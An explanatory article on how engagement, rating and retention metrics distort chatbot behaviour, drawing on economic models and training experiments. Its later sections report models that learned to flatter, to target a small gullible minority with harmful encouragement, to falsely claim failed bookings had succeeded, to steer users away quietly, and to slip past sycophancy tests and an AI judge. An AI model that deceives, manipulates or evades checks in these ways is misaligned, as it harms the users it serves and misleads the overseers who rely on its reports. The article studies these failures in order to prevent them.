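# How optimising for engagement, speed and task completion distorts what AI systems say

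## How usage figures come to shape what an AI says

Engagement optimisation means training, selecting or designing a system to increase some measure of how much people use it. For an AI chatbot such as ChatGPT, the measure might be how many messages people send or what share of users return the next day. Companies are also guided by figures that do not strictly measure use, such as the ratings people give to replies, the speed of an answer, and the number of tasks an AI agent (a system that carries out work on its own) marks as complete.

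Usage figures such as clicks and return visits are proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for good help, which is hard to measure. The company rarely learns whether someone made a better decision after a conversation or understood their lab results correctly, and this usually becomes clear only much later. It can record clicks and return visits immediately and with little effort. These figures do track quality to some extent, since people tend to abandon a useless product. But a reply can also raise them without helping the user, for instance by flattering the user or dragging the conversation out.

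### The precedent in social media

Social media companies met this problem first. The large platforms came to rank the posts in users' feeds mostly by predicted engagement. In April 2023, Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, including whether a user would reply to a post or stay on it for at least two minutes. Critics worried that such a ranking would favour posts that grab attention over those people would choose on reflection.

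Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, studied 806 American Twitter users. A browser extension collected the first ten posts that the engagement-ranked feed would have shown each person, and the researchers compared them with the ten most recent posts from accounts that person followed. Participants judged all the posts in shuffled order. Posts from the ranked feed expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread), and more hostility towards political opponents, by 0.24. When asked whether they wanted to see posts like these, participants slightly preferred the ranked feed overall, by 0.06, but preferred the chronological feed for political posts, by 0.18. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranked feed made people spend more time on the site.

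The audit captured one moment, so it cannot show lasting harm, and its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users overall. Milli and colleagues themselves cite a large experiment on Facebook and Instagram feeds that found no significant effect on hostility between partisans. Newer research supports the audit's findings on what the ranking selects. *Social media algorithms on X promote content that conflicts with your values* (Petrova, 2026) reports a study in which the feed on X, as Twitter is now called, favoured posts at odds with readers' own values. The researchers suspect that people reply to such posts to argue, and even an angry reply counts as engagement.

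Optimising a chatbot for a usage figure can affect its wording, tone and advice because it composes the text itself, whereas a feed algorithm can only choose among posts that other people wrote.

### Four replies to one question

Suppose a user hates her job, has four months of savings and no other job offer, and wants to open a bakery. She asks a chatbot whether to quit this week.

One possible reply is "Keep the job until the bakery covers its own costs, because your savings would be gone by spring." This is persuasion because it tries to change what she does by giving her a reason she can check and reject.

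Telling her "Everyone who waits regrets it, and I'm the only one who really believes in you" might also sway her, but it would do so by inventing a fact and exploiting her loneliness. Influencing people by deceiving them or exploiting a weakness is manipulation.

The reply "Quit! You have a rare gift, and the town will be lucky to have your bread" is sycophantic, because the system has never tasted her bread. Sycophancy is agreement, praise or validation that the facts or the user's interests do not warrant. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a paper calling for chatbots that serve long-term well-being, defines it similarly, as unjustified agreement or endorsement, and distinguishes it from empathy. A system can empathise by telling her that the job sounds exhausting, without endorsing her decision by saying that she is therefore right to quit.

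Finally, the chatbot might give the same sound advice as in the first reply, but spread it over nine paragraphs with headings, a row of emojis and a statement about how moved it is by her courage. The advice is still right, but it is harder for her to find. This is excessive expression, which is output that is longer, warmer, more emphatic or more emotional than the request calls for.

Real replies can fit more than one of these labels. A manipulative message can use praise to win her over, and a sycophantic answer is often effusive too. The labels also describe how a reply influences her, not whether it leads her to the right conclusion, so a manipulative reply could push her towards the right choice and a persuasive one could be mistaken. A reply can fit any of the labels without the chatbot intending anything.

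### One update, from training to release

A language model first learns to predict text from an enormous body of writing. Post-training then turns it into a chatbot, and companies repeat this second phase for each update. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the steps for ChatGPT. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), by Nie, Guan and colleagues at Meta, gives an unusually detailed account of the process for a product that openly pursues engagement. It covers 15 versions of the model behind the user-made AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger.

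In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate a collection of good responses written by people or earlier models. Usage figures can influence which responses are chosen. Nie and colleagues took prompts from real conversations, had models write several candidate replies to each, scored the candidates automatically and kept the best one if it passed a threshold. The ranking depended partly on two small models trained on user behaviour. One predicted whether the user would give a thumbs-up, and the other predicted whether the user would send another message within ten minutes. The next chatbot then learned to imitate the selected replies.

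**Reinforcement learning.** Now the model writes its own replies, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. OpenAI says its signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe and in line with the company's written rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it. The result also depends on how much weight each signal carries. In an invented example, a blunt reply to the would-be baker scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.4 for predicted approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.8. If accuracy carries 80% of the weight, the blunt reply wins by 0.80 to 0.64. With equal weights, the flattering reply wins by 0.70 to 0.65, and training pushes the model towards it even though nobody has changed what counts as accurate. In April 2025 OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to an update of GPT-4o, then withdrew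 the update within days because it was too sycophantic.

A return visit is harder to use as a reward. It comes a day later, it can't be traced to a single reply, and engineers can't calculate how a small change inside the model would affect it. Meta instead used a reward model, which is trained to predict how people would judge a reply. Nie and colleagues asked paid annotators to rank replies by how engaging they were, then trained their main reward model on those choices. The business goal therefore entered training through the annotators' instructions, before any user tried the product.

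**Offline tests and hands-on testing.** Engineers test the candidate model on fixed sets of questions in subjects such as mathematics and coding, and also check its chat style and safety. Usage data can influence the results if a reward model trained on engaging replies helps score the answers, as one did at Meta. Experienced staff also talk to the candidate for hours. OpenAI calls these sessions "vibe checks" and values them for catching problems that automated tests and user data miss. Because the sessions produce impressions, their findings are easy to overrule when the numbers look good.

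In an **A/B test**, the company gives randomly chosen groups of users different versions of the model and compares what they do. OpenAI looks at thumbs ratings, preferences between two replies shown side by side, and usage patterns. Meta typically gave 10% of traffic to the new model and 10% to the old one for a week. It also used these tests to choose training methods. Nie and colleagues tested two reinforcement learning algorithms from the same starting point and adopted one after it raised the share of days on which people used the product by 1.52%.

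**The launch decision.** People weigh the test results and decide whether to launch, and by this stage usage is also a business goal. OpenAI's *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* reports record numbers of daily and weekly users as evidence of growth. Such a goal can guide designers long before any test. Meta's team, for example, let its characters send unrequested pictures, and named this as the main source of engagement gains in the version that introduced it.

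### Selection without training

A usage figure can shape a chatbot even if it never serves as a reward signal. The clearest example is Ash, a mental-health support chatbot run by Slingshot AI. In *SAGE*, Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026) changed only Ash's system prompt, the standing instructions its model receives before each conversation. In each of eight rounds, AI agents studied recent conversations and proposed rewritten prompts, clinicians reviewed them, and up to three went to random groups of users for about 48 hours. If any candidates passed the safety checks and brought more people back the next day than the current prompt did, the best one replaced it.

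Most of the individual gains were too small to tell from chance. Multiplied together, the gains came to 29.4%, but that figure is too high because picking the top scorer each time also favours lucky results. Correcting for this, Zhu and colleagues estimate a gain of 13.2% in next-day return, with a plausible range of 4.4% to 22.7%. This can happen without the model having any goal of bringing users back, because people kept whichever instructions had that effect and the effects accumulated.

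Which prompts the process selects depends on what the company checks besides the return rate. In the fourth round, a prompt favouring brevity had an acceptable return rate, but 13.78% of its messages were sycophantic, against 2.72% for the current prompt. A separate sycophancy check blocked it. In the next round, the winning change was labelled "Honest over agreeable". So selecting for return visits does not always favour flattery, at least among prompts that clinicians have already reviewed.

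### What the measures count

| Measure | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | Thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a reply, or a choice between two replies | Everyone who presses nothing, and whatever the user finds out later |
| Mean conversation length | Average number of user messages in a session | Whether people kept writing out of interest or because they still had no answer |
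| Retention | Share of users still returning after a set number of days | Why they return, and those who got what they needed and left |
| Daily users | Number of different people who use the product on a given day | What any of them got out of it |
| Latency | Time a user waits for a response | Whether a slower answer would have been better |
| Completion rate | Share of tasks that end up marked as done | Whether the work does what the user wanted |

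Ratings seem the most direct of these measures because they record the user's opinion, but they also depend on when people choose to give one. Nie and colleagues found that people often skip the thumbs-up button when a chatbot asks a clarifying question and press it once they get a concrete answer. A model trained to predict thumbs-ups therefore scores a wordy answer above a useful question. People also tend to press the button at the end of a conversation, when they are saying thanks and goodbye, so the model gives flattery high scores too. For these reasons the Meta team kept such predictions out of reinforcement learning and used them only to help choose training examples.

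Retention is easier to defend than time spent as a measure of success. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) rejects time spent and clicks, and adds that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. The company does track whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, reasoning that they come back to what is useful. This is better than counting minutes, because a short, successful visit no longer looks like a failure. But it doesn't distinguish a user who returns because the advice was good from one who returns because the chatbot always agrees with her. Zhu and colleagues make a more careful case. Many users stop filling in symptom questionnaires, which are a burden, whereas return visits are recorded automatically, and on Ash heavier use is associated with greater improvement in depression scores. That is a correlation, and people who are getting better may find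 it easier to keep using an app. The paper concedes that lasting benefit takes too long to appear for anyone to test each change against it. Anderson and colleagues see the same difficulty across the industry, where training drifts towards signals that are plentiful and quick to collect, unlike regret or progress towards a goal.

The way a measure is calculated can also mislead. Meta's "engagement depth" averages activity only over people who used the product during the test week. If a new version drove away its lightest users and changed nothing for the rest, depth would rise. "Engagement breadth", which Meta reports alongside it, would fall in that case because it averages the share of active days over everyone.

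Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a good measure of something tends to become a worse one once people make it a target. The harder a company tries to raise the measure, the more of the gain comes from changes that raise the number without improving what it was meant to track.

On conversations from real users, the reward model preferred version 12 of Meta's model to the previous version 70.7% of the time, compared with 50% to 65% for successful updates. In the live test, engagement breadth barely changed and engagement depth fell by 2.9%. Emoji use had also risen sharply. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had exploited the reward model's errors, and from then on they aimed to keep the rate at which it preferred a new version below 65%. That limit guards against gains in reward score that don't raise engagement. It doesn't protect users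 when engagement conflicts with their interests, because an update that kept people chatting to their detriment would still pass the live test.

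## Theory: when a higher score means a worse answer

Economists and computer scientists have used simple mathematical models to identify conditions under which optimising a proxy leads to higher scores but worse answers. An invented example introduces most of the ideas.

### Choosing among four replies

Suppose a chatbot can give four replies to the same question. Each has a quality, q, and a "hook", h, meaning flattery or anything else that pleases people or keeps them talking without helping them. Hooks do some harm, so a reply's real value to the user is q − 0.5h. The company can't see that value, only a score, q + b·h, where b is how much each point of hook adds to the score.

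| Reply | Quality | Hook | Value to the user | Score if b = 0.3 | Score if b = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| B | 7 | 2 | 6 | 7.6 | 8.6 |
| C | 6 | 4 | 4 | 7.2 | 9.2 |
| D | 5 | 3 | 3.5 | 5.9 | 7.4 |

When b is below 0.5, A has the highest score, so a company that selects by score still gives the user the best reply, even if its measure rewards flattery a little. At exactly 0.5, A, B and C tie. Above 0.5, C has the highest score, although it is worth only 4 to the user and A is worth 8. Raising b from 0.49 to 0.51 halves the value of the reply the user gets. D never has the highest score, because C is higher in both quality and hook.

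The threshold depends on which replies are available. Moving from A to B, or from B to C, loses one point of quality and gains two points of hook, which raises the score only if a point of hook counts for more than half a point of quality. Suppose further training finds a fifth reply that flatters as much as C but has a quality of 7.5. It is worth 5.5 to the user, and it outscores A once b exceeds 0.125. A measure that did no harm with four candidates can therefore start doing harm when training gets better at finding replies that add hook with little loss of quality.

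Companies usually combine several signals. Suppose one signal equals the true value, the other is the score with b = 0.8, and w is the weight on the score. A's total is always 8, because both signals give it 8. C's total is 4(1 − w) + 9.2w, or 4 + 5.2w, so C wins once w is above about 0.77. As w rises, the flawed signal has no effect on which reply the user gets until w passes that threshold, when the reply worth 4 replaces the one worth 8. This is why reweighting signals, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, can change a model's behaviour abruptly.

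No company has a signal that equals the true value. If the better signal also added 0.2 points for each hook, C would score highest once w passed 0.5.

### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms covered by Goodhart's law. It uses G for the true goal and M for the metric, and examines how the relationship between them can change when someone selects for high values of M.

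In the **regressional** case, M is G plus random noise, so the highest-scoring replies tend to be lucky as well as good. If quality and noise both follow a bell curve and vary equally, the best guess is that half of any reply's lead over the average score reflects quality. The user still gains from the selection, but by less than the difference in scores. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. It treats the regressional variant as the easiest to overcome, because anyone who knows how noisy the measure is can discount high scores in advance.

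Much depends on how large the rare errors are. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same sum of goal and error. The effect is very weak when the errors follow a bell curve. It becomes strong when they follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, so that enormous errors are more common than enormously good answers. Among the top-scoring answers, a higher score then goes with a lower true value. A reward model could be accurate on average and still have this problem, because average accuracy is a poor measure of its worst mistakes.

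**Extremal** effects arise when selection favours scores so extreme that the usual relationship between score and quality no longer holds. Among ordinary replies, the warmer ones may well be more helpful, but replies far warmer than any the raters saw may not be. The failed version 12 of Meta's character model appears to be an example.

The **causal** variant occurs when training increases a feature that correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives answer length as an example. Informative answers tend to be both long and good, so a reward model may learn to use length as a sign of quality. Training then produces longer answers, but padding adds no information.

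An **adversarial** effect requires another party with different goals. Manheim and Garrabrant cite the story that British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* says its experiments were unlikely to capture such effects because its models were too weak to pursue adversarial strategies, but warns that later systems might be able to.

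The worked example is mainly causal because its score equals the true value plus an error of (b + 0.5)h, which a writer can add on purpose.

### Neglecting what nobody measures

The hook in the example is harmful in itself. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) shows that rewarding something entirely worthwhile can also cause trouble. In its model, an employer (the principal) pays a worker (the agent) partly according to measured results.

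One of their cases is a homeowner who hires a contractor. The homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time, but can't measure courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice. The model assumes that:

- the contractor's costs depend only on total effort, so effort on one task makes effort on the other more expensive;
- pay rises in a straight line with measured performance;
- the contractor will willingly do a certain amount of work for a flat fee, and doesn't mind how to divide it;
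- the job is worth nothing to the homeowner if the unmeasured part gets no attention.

Under these assumptions, the best bonus for punctuality is zero, even if the contractor doesn't mind financial risk. With any positive bonus, the contractor puts all their effort into finishing on time, and the job is worth nothing. With a flat fee, the contractor is willing to follow the homeowner's instructions about both parts.

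The result is this stark because all effort spent on one task is taken from the other, and one of the tasks is essential but can't be measured. Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider teachers whose pay depends on pupils' scores in basic skills, while nobody can measure how well they teach higher-order thinking. The best bonus is smaller if work on basic skills makes teaching higher-order thinking harder, and larger if it makes it easier. So it can still make sense to reward an incomplete measure, provided that pursuing it also helps with what it leaves out.

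For a chatbot, the measured task might be earning a thumbs-up and the unmeasured one giving advice that turns out well months later. The comparison is loose in one respect, because a contractor will do some work for a flat fee, whereas what a chatbot does without a given reward depends on its earlier training. Still, Meta's decision to keep thumbs-up predictions out of reinforcement learning amounts to setting that bonus at zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest restricting what the agent may do instead of rewarding good behaviour. The separate sycophancy check that blocked one of Ash's prompts was such a restriction.

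### Staying longer than one wants

A measure can also mislead when users act against their own wishes. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to a party host who refills a bowl of crisps after a guest empties it. The guest may have loved the crisps, or may be hoping someone will take the bowl away.

Their model gives each user two decision-makers, one impulsive and one considered. The impulsive one reacts only to the item just consumed, and if that item appeals to it, the user goes straight on to the next. Otherwise the considered one decides whether to stay, taking the future into account, including the time the impulsive one will waste. The considered one also decides whether to visit at all, and in the model its preferences are the user's real ones. The platform wants to make users happy, but it can observe only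 how long they stay.

Let v be the average value of an item, and let time spent elsewhere be worth 1 per item. After each item, the considered self still wants more with probability c. The impulsive self carries on with probability p, which Kleinberg and colleagues call the content's "moreishness". A visit then has these averages:

- length = 1/(1 − c) + p/(1 − p)
- net benefit = (v − 1)/(1 − c) − p/(1 − p)

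The term p/(1 − p) is the time the user spends on the platform after she has had enough. It increases length and reduces benefit by the same amount. For v = 3 and c = 0.5, the results are as follows.

| Moreishness (p) | Average length in items | Net benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| Above 0.8 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

Visits are longest at the value of p where the user gains nothing from them. If p rises any further, she quits altogether, so a company that kept raising it would see steady growth followed by a sudden collapse.

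Moreish content can benefit users. Suppose more moreish items are also more valuable, so that v = 3 + 2p. Net benefit then rises from 4 at p = 0 to 5 at p = 0.5, before falling to zero at about p = 0.88. Up to p = 0.5, a company that maximised visit length would be helping its users, but its data on visit length would look the same as when it was harming them.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the content that maximises engagement is strictly worse for the user than the best available, it must either be more moreish or hold the user's interest for longer while giving less value per item. The second can happen without any lapse of self-control, as when someone has to watch a long series of instructional videos and one short video would have done. A chatbot that spreads one answer over six messages would be another example. If no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally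 valuable, maximising engagement comes close to maximising benefit.

The model describes feeds, but a chatbot user has to write the next message, which gives her considered self a chance to stop. Kleinberg and colleagues make a similar point about video sites that require viewers to choose the next video, but add that tempting previews can trigger the impulse again. A chatbot's suggested follow-up questions might do the same.

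### Changing what the user wants

In all the models so far, the user's wishes stay fixed. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model a system that can change those wishes. At each step, the user's state of mind, including preferences, beliefs and emotions, determines how the user would rate the system's actions. Those actions can change the state of mind and therefore later ratings.

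In their main example, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories and gives −100 points to a system that shows him one. But seeing it makes him a believer, and he gives +100 points for each one after that. If the system keeps showing them, its total is −100 after one step, zero after two and positive from the third onwards. Training that adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them will therefore favour converting him, although he would have objected at the start.

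Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for a user with two possible states of mind who can't return to the original one after leaving it. If the system can get a higher long-run average rating after the change than it ever could without it, influencing the user becomes the best strategy once the planning horizon (the number of future steps that count) is long enough.

Shortening the horizon removes some of these incentives and creates others. Clickbait gets a click now but reduces trust later, so it scores well when only the next click counts and poorly over a longer period. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for that reason.

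A company can score a chatbot by the preferences a person had at the start or by their judgement at the end, but either choice can cause problems. If it uses the initial preferences, a therapy chatbot may go on encouraging unhealthy patterns of thought that the person would otherwise have come to question. Using the final judgement rewards any influence that leaves the person satisfied. Carroll and colleagues argue that the usual way of training chatbots on human feedback resembles this second choice, because people compare replies after reading them. Flattery, an authoritative tone or leaving out awkward information can all sway that comparison.

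They examine eight objectives. Under the most cautious, a system is acceptable only if every possible version of the user would prefer it to no system at all. In Bob's case, the only policy that passes is to do nothing. Each of the other seven either allows unwanted influence or is too restrictive to be of much use.

Deciding which influence is unwanted takes a moral judgement about how the change came about. The mathematics alone isn't enough, because the same numbers could also describe a good teacher who wins over a reluctant pupil.

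### Do people return to what helps them?

The main objection to these arguments is that users can leave. If a chatbot flatters people and advises them badly, they will eventually notice, so a company that optimises for return visits will end up optimising for help. *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) builds this idea into a model of recommendations. A user's rate of return rises when the benefit she gets exceeds a natural rate of decay and falls when it doesn't, so a service that regularly provides too little benefit loses her.

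Kleinberg and colleagues' model gives the objection some support. In it, impulse can prolong a visit, but users decide deliberately whether to visit. If users differ in how good their alternatives are, then as content becomes harder to stop consuming, the people who still come may stay longer, but fewer people come. Measuring how often people visit can therefore reveal a problem that isn't visible in how long they stay. Trials with real users have measured a gap between conversation length and retention.

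Research on recommender systems also provides evidence. *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (2024) examines "tolerance", in which a user's hesitation over an item turns into engagement that she didn't want. Relabelling this engagement as a bad sign in the training data improved next-day retention. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), which reports on a workshop of 18 experts, most of them from major platforms, concludes that signals other than engagement can improve outcomes for both platforms and society. That conclusion is informed opinion, not a measurement, and several participants' employers had an interest in the answer.

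But a return visit shows only that the user expects to be at least as well off as if she stayed away. In the table above, she is still willing to visit when p is 0.8 and her net benefit is zero. A company that maximises time spent, and tracks retention only to make sure people don't leave, will push her to that point. Maximising the number of people who return is safer, because those with good alternatives will come back only if they benefit more.

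The problem can also arise when users have no trouble with self-control. *Engagement Maximization* (Hébert and Zhong, 2022) models a fully rational user who wants information for a decision, prefers not to wait and can stop at any time. The platform chooses what information she sees so as to get as much of her attention as possible. In the model, she ends up no better off than if she had decided without the platform's information.

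In their simplest example, a user chooses between two actions, gaining 1 if she is right and losing 1 if she is wrong. If she could choose her own information, she would pick a source that is right about 73% of the time and answers fairly soon, for a net benefit of 0.24. The platform can instead offer one that is right about 92% of the time but takes more than three and a half times as long on average. The longer wait reduces her net benefit to 0.02, yet at every moment she is slightly better off waiting than giving up. The platform can extend the wait until she gains nothing, even though the answer she gets is better than the one she would have chosen.

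This result requires a platform that knows the user's preferences perfectly and can send any information it likes. When Hébert and Zhong allow the user's beliefs to move only gradually, in some circumstances she gets the full benefit instead. They also compare her outcome with having no information at all. If a rival chatbot would answer at once, the user has a better alternative, which the first company must at least match.

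Deception can produce a similar outcome. *Sweet Little Lies* (Pahuja, Guo and Syed, 2026) models an emotional-support chatbot that knows whether a user needs support, while the user has only a rough idea. The user keeps talking if she thinks she is likely enough to need it. To maximise engagement, the chatbot tells the truth to everyone who needs support and tells some users who are fine that they need it too. If 30% of users need support and each will talk only when the chance of needing it is at least 50%, the chatbot can mislead 43% of the users who are fine. Engagement rises from zero to 60%, but the average user's payoff stays at 0.35, the same as if nobody had used the chatbot.

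Pahuja and colleagues' conclusion that the lying does not reduce the user's payoff holds only in comparison with not using the chatbot. With their payoffs, a chatbot that always told the truth would give the average user 0.50, so the lies take away everything she could have gained. Users' own sense of how they feel limits the damage. If that sense is right 75% of the time, and the chatbot has to convince even those who feel fine, the share it can mislead falls from 43% to 14%.

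How well a return visit measures helpfulness therefore depends on the kind of help. A programmer who asks for code can run it within a minute, switch to a rival chatbot if it fails, and will probably need more code tomorrow. Her return is good evidence that the chatbot helped. The would-be baker may not learn for a year whether she was right to quit, and until then every encouraging conversation is a reason to come back. Competition won't help her much if she can't tell good advice from flattery, because the rivals will have the same incentive to flatter. Even once the outcome is known, it is hard to trace to any one reply, which Anderson and colleagues describe as a credit-assignment problem.

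Retention doesn't count people who got what they needed and left. It can also be misleading when the system has changed what a person wants. Someone like Bob may return often and sincerely say he is happy, but that doesn't show whether the change was good for him.

### The size of the effect

None of these models can show how large the distortion is in a real chatbot. The numbers in the four-reply example and Bob's ratings are invented. Whether such a system does harm depends on which side of a threshold it falls. To find out which side, a company would need to know how much flattery adds to its measure, how much flattery harms users and how much quality the replies lose when the model flatters.

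Some of the missing quantities are measurable in principle. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking users how long they wanted to stay and comparing that with how long they stayed, as a rough gauge of moreishness. They also suggest using surveys to check whether changes that increase engagement raise or lower satisfaction. Their model leaves out habit formation, which may matter a great deal for a product people use every day.

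## Training experiments: what models learn when rewarded for approval

Researchers can work out in theory which replies a flawed reward favours, but training can only reinforce replies that a chatbot produces. A cautious chatbot might never encourage a gambler, so training would have no such reply to reinforce. To find out what a chatbot learns from a reward, researchers can train it on that reward and compare its replies before and after.

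In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when a company trains a model on its own users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which cost nothing to collect, instead of paying annotators. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already been through safety training, and used other AI models to play the users.

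### The training loop

Before training began, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, wrote about 130,000 opening situations, each with a message from an invented user. Every round of training then went through the same steps:

1. The chatbot replied to a new batch of situations. Some conversations ended after one reply and others after two.
2. A second model took the user's point of view and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The score was an average of the possible ratings, weighted by how likely the model was to give each one. If it was equally likely to give 8 or 9, the reply scored 8.5.
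3. The top sixteenth of conversations counted as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. In a batch of 160, that made ten of each. The rest played no further part.
4. An algorithm called KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization) adjusted the chatbot so that replies like those in the first group became more likely and replies like those in the second became less likely.
5. The adjusted chatbot started the next round, and the process continued until the scores stopped rising.

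The thumbs-up in step 3 is relative to the other replies in the batch. Even if every reply advises against gambling, the mildest warnings may rank in the top sixteenth, in which case the next round starts from a slightly more indulgent chatbot.

### Four settings

The original model behaved well in most conversations, but within a few rounds of training, harmful replies had become common in all four settings that Williams and colleagues built.

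In "therapy talk", users describe a problem they want to give in to, such as drinking, theft or violence, and rate the chatbot highly if it agrees. One user, a pharmacist with a lottery addiction, was thinking of taking medicine from work and selling it to buy more tickets. The trained model called her plan clever and told her to watch the inventory so that nobody would notice.

The "political questions" setting rewarded agreement. The chatbot learned to infer a user's politics from the question and to agree strongly, even with extreme views. The original model was already fairly sycophantic here, and training made it more so.

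In the "action advice" scenario, users were undecided about doing something risky, such as smoking or skipping their medication. Another model estimated how likely the chatbot's reply was to lead them to do it. Users who went ahead had a good experience and tended to rate the rest of the conversation more highly. This rewarded the chatbot for getting users to take the risk, and it learned to leave out the dangers. Williams and colleagues concede that this setup is unrealistic.

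"Booking assistance" is closer to ordinary commercial use. A user asks for a flight, a hotel room, a restaurant table or event tickets, and the chatbot calls a booking tool that always fails. The user can't see the error and tends to give a low rating if the chatbot mentions it. The chatbot learned to avoid that rating by claiming that the booking had succeeded, trying to talk the user out of booking, or continuing to ask for details as if it hadn't yet attempted the booking.

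The booking result depends less on unusual users than the therapy result does. Any user who can't see the tool's output may give a good rating to a false report of success. The same problem arises with deployed agents that do longer tasks. The user would eventually find out that the report was false, but by then the rating would already have been used in training.

### Targeting a small minority

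In the first therapy experiments, every user rewarded encouragement. Many real people with an addiction would prefer honest advice, so Williams and colleagues then made most users rate good advice highly, while a minority, whom they call "gameable", still rewarded harmful encouragement. Background notes, similar to a chatbot's memory of earlier conversations, described the gameable users as gullible or over-dependent and the others as independent.

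Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. This strategy earns the highest possible score because each group gets the responses it rewards. The gameable users fared about equally badly whether they were a small or a large share of the population. In a blog post, also titled *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, the researchers argue that the number of examples from such users matters more than their share. A product with a million rated conversations would have 20,000 from a group that made up 2% of users.

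The model could learn which users to target even without the word "gullible" in the notes. In a follow-up with equal numbers of both kinds of user, the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour. The model learned to encourage users who liked red and to give proper advice to those who liked blue, and it learned this faster than it had with the descriptions of character. In another version, its only clue was how the user responded during the conversation. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and in 20% of those with everyone else. So when the chatbot can't tell the groups apart, people who never rewarded bad advice can receive it too.

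### What the usual tests missed

Williams and colleagues gave their trained models two public tests for sycophancy and one for toxicity. In the first sycophancy test, the model answers quiz questions, sometimes with a note that the user believes a wrong answer. In the second, it gives feedback on a poem, an argument or a mathematical solution, sometimes with a note that the user wrote it or likes it. The toxicity test measures how offensively the model completes unfinished sentences.

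Test scores hardly changed. They worsened a little for the political model and for the therapy model trained entirely on gameable users. When only 2% of users were gameable, the therapy model scored the same as before training. The action-advice model even became less sycophantic on the tests while its advice got worse.

The tests don't resemble the conversations in which the problem occurs. Their quiz questions don't come from dependent users looking for permission to relapse, and a friendly endorsement of gambling contains no offensive words. Williams and colleagues compare the result to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular cue. Attackers usually plant backdoors on purpose, but this behaviour arose from ordinary ratings. The researchers expected the tests to reveal much more of the problem if the questions included the gameable users' traits. However,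 a company would first have to know which traits to include, and it would be unlikely to guess one as arbitrary as a favourite colour.

Williams and colleagues had a trained therapy model write private notes before replying, which it had never done in training. It occasionally wrote openly about exploiting a user's weakness. Far more often, it argued that the harmful advice was good for the user, so a monitor looking for stated bad intentions would have missed most of these cases. In one test, the background stated that thousands of doctors were certain the user would die painfully after taking methamphetamine. The model still recommended the drug in its notes and concluded that "the doctors are wrong, and I am right". The researchers call this "motivated reasoning", though they warn that such notes may not reflect how the model arrives at its answer.

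### Safety data and a judge

The first remedy was to mix standard safety examples into every round of training. The examples came from public datasets in which people had compared safer and less safe replies. They did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up as much as 75% of the training data. In therapy conversations, they improved the model's scores on the sycophancy and toxicity tests, but the model kept giving harmful advice, so a company relying on those tests would have wrongly concluded that the remedy had worked.

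The second remedy used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, as a judge. It read each conversation before training and removed any it considered harmful, whatever the user's rating. The researchers tried giving the judge a simple instruction, a set of written principles and a five-point scale of harm. They also tried using the rejected conversations as thumbs-down examples instead of discarding them. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly the best and none solved the problem everywhere, with failures of two different kinds.

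In therapy talk and political questions, the judge identified most of the harmful conversations and removed them from the training data. The chatbot still became harmful by learning from the borderline replies that remained. For example, if the judge removes every reply that endorses gambling, "I can see why it's tempting, but be careful" may still get a higher rating than "Please stop". The chatbot learns that more indulgent replies get better ratings and extends the pattern to replies the judge would have removed. By the end of therapy training, the judge was rejecting almost every conversation. It would have been more useful for screening replies before they reached users, since it could identify most of the bad ones in these two settings.

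In booking assistance, filtering with the judge stopped the chatbot from learning to claim false bookings, but the chatbot learned to discourage users from booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather. The judge missed this behaviour. It could see the failed tool calls, and its instructions gave hiding an error from the user as an example of deception, but a remark about the weather looks harmless when read alone. Users would soon discover that a booking was false, but they might never notice that they had been steered away from making one. Similarly, in action advice, the judge often failed to recognise subtle encouragement.

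### Was the result built in?

The researchers wrote the instructions that made simulated users reward bad behaviour, so it may seem unsurprising that the chatbot supplied it. Williams and colleagues reply that they set out to show that such behaviour can emerge in plausible conditions, not to measure how common it is. They also give reasons to expect real ratings to be exploitable:

- people like agreement;
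- they rate a reply before its consequences appear;
- they can't see everything the system did;
- a few may reward bad behaviour on purpose.

The 2% result means that only a small minority has to behave like the simulated users.

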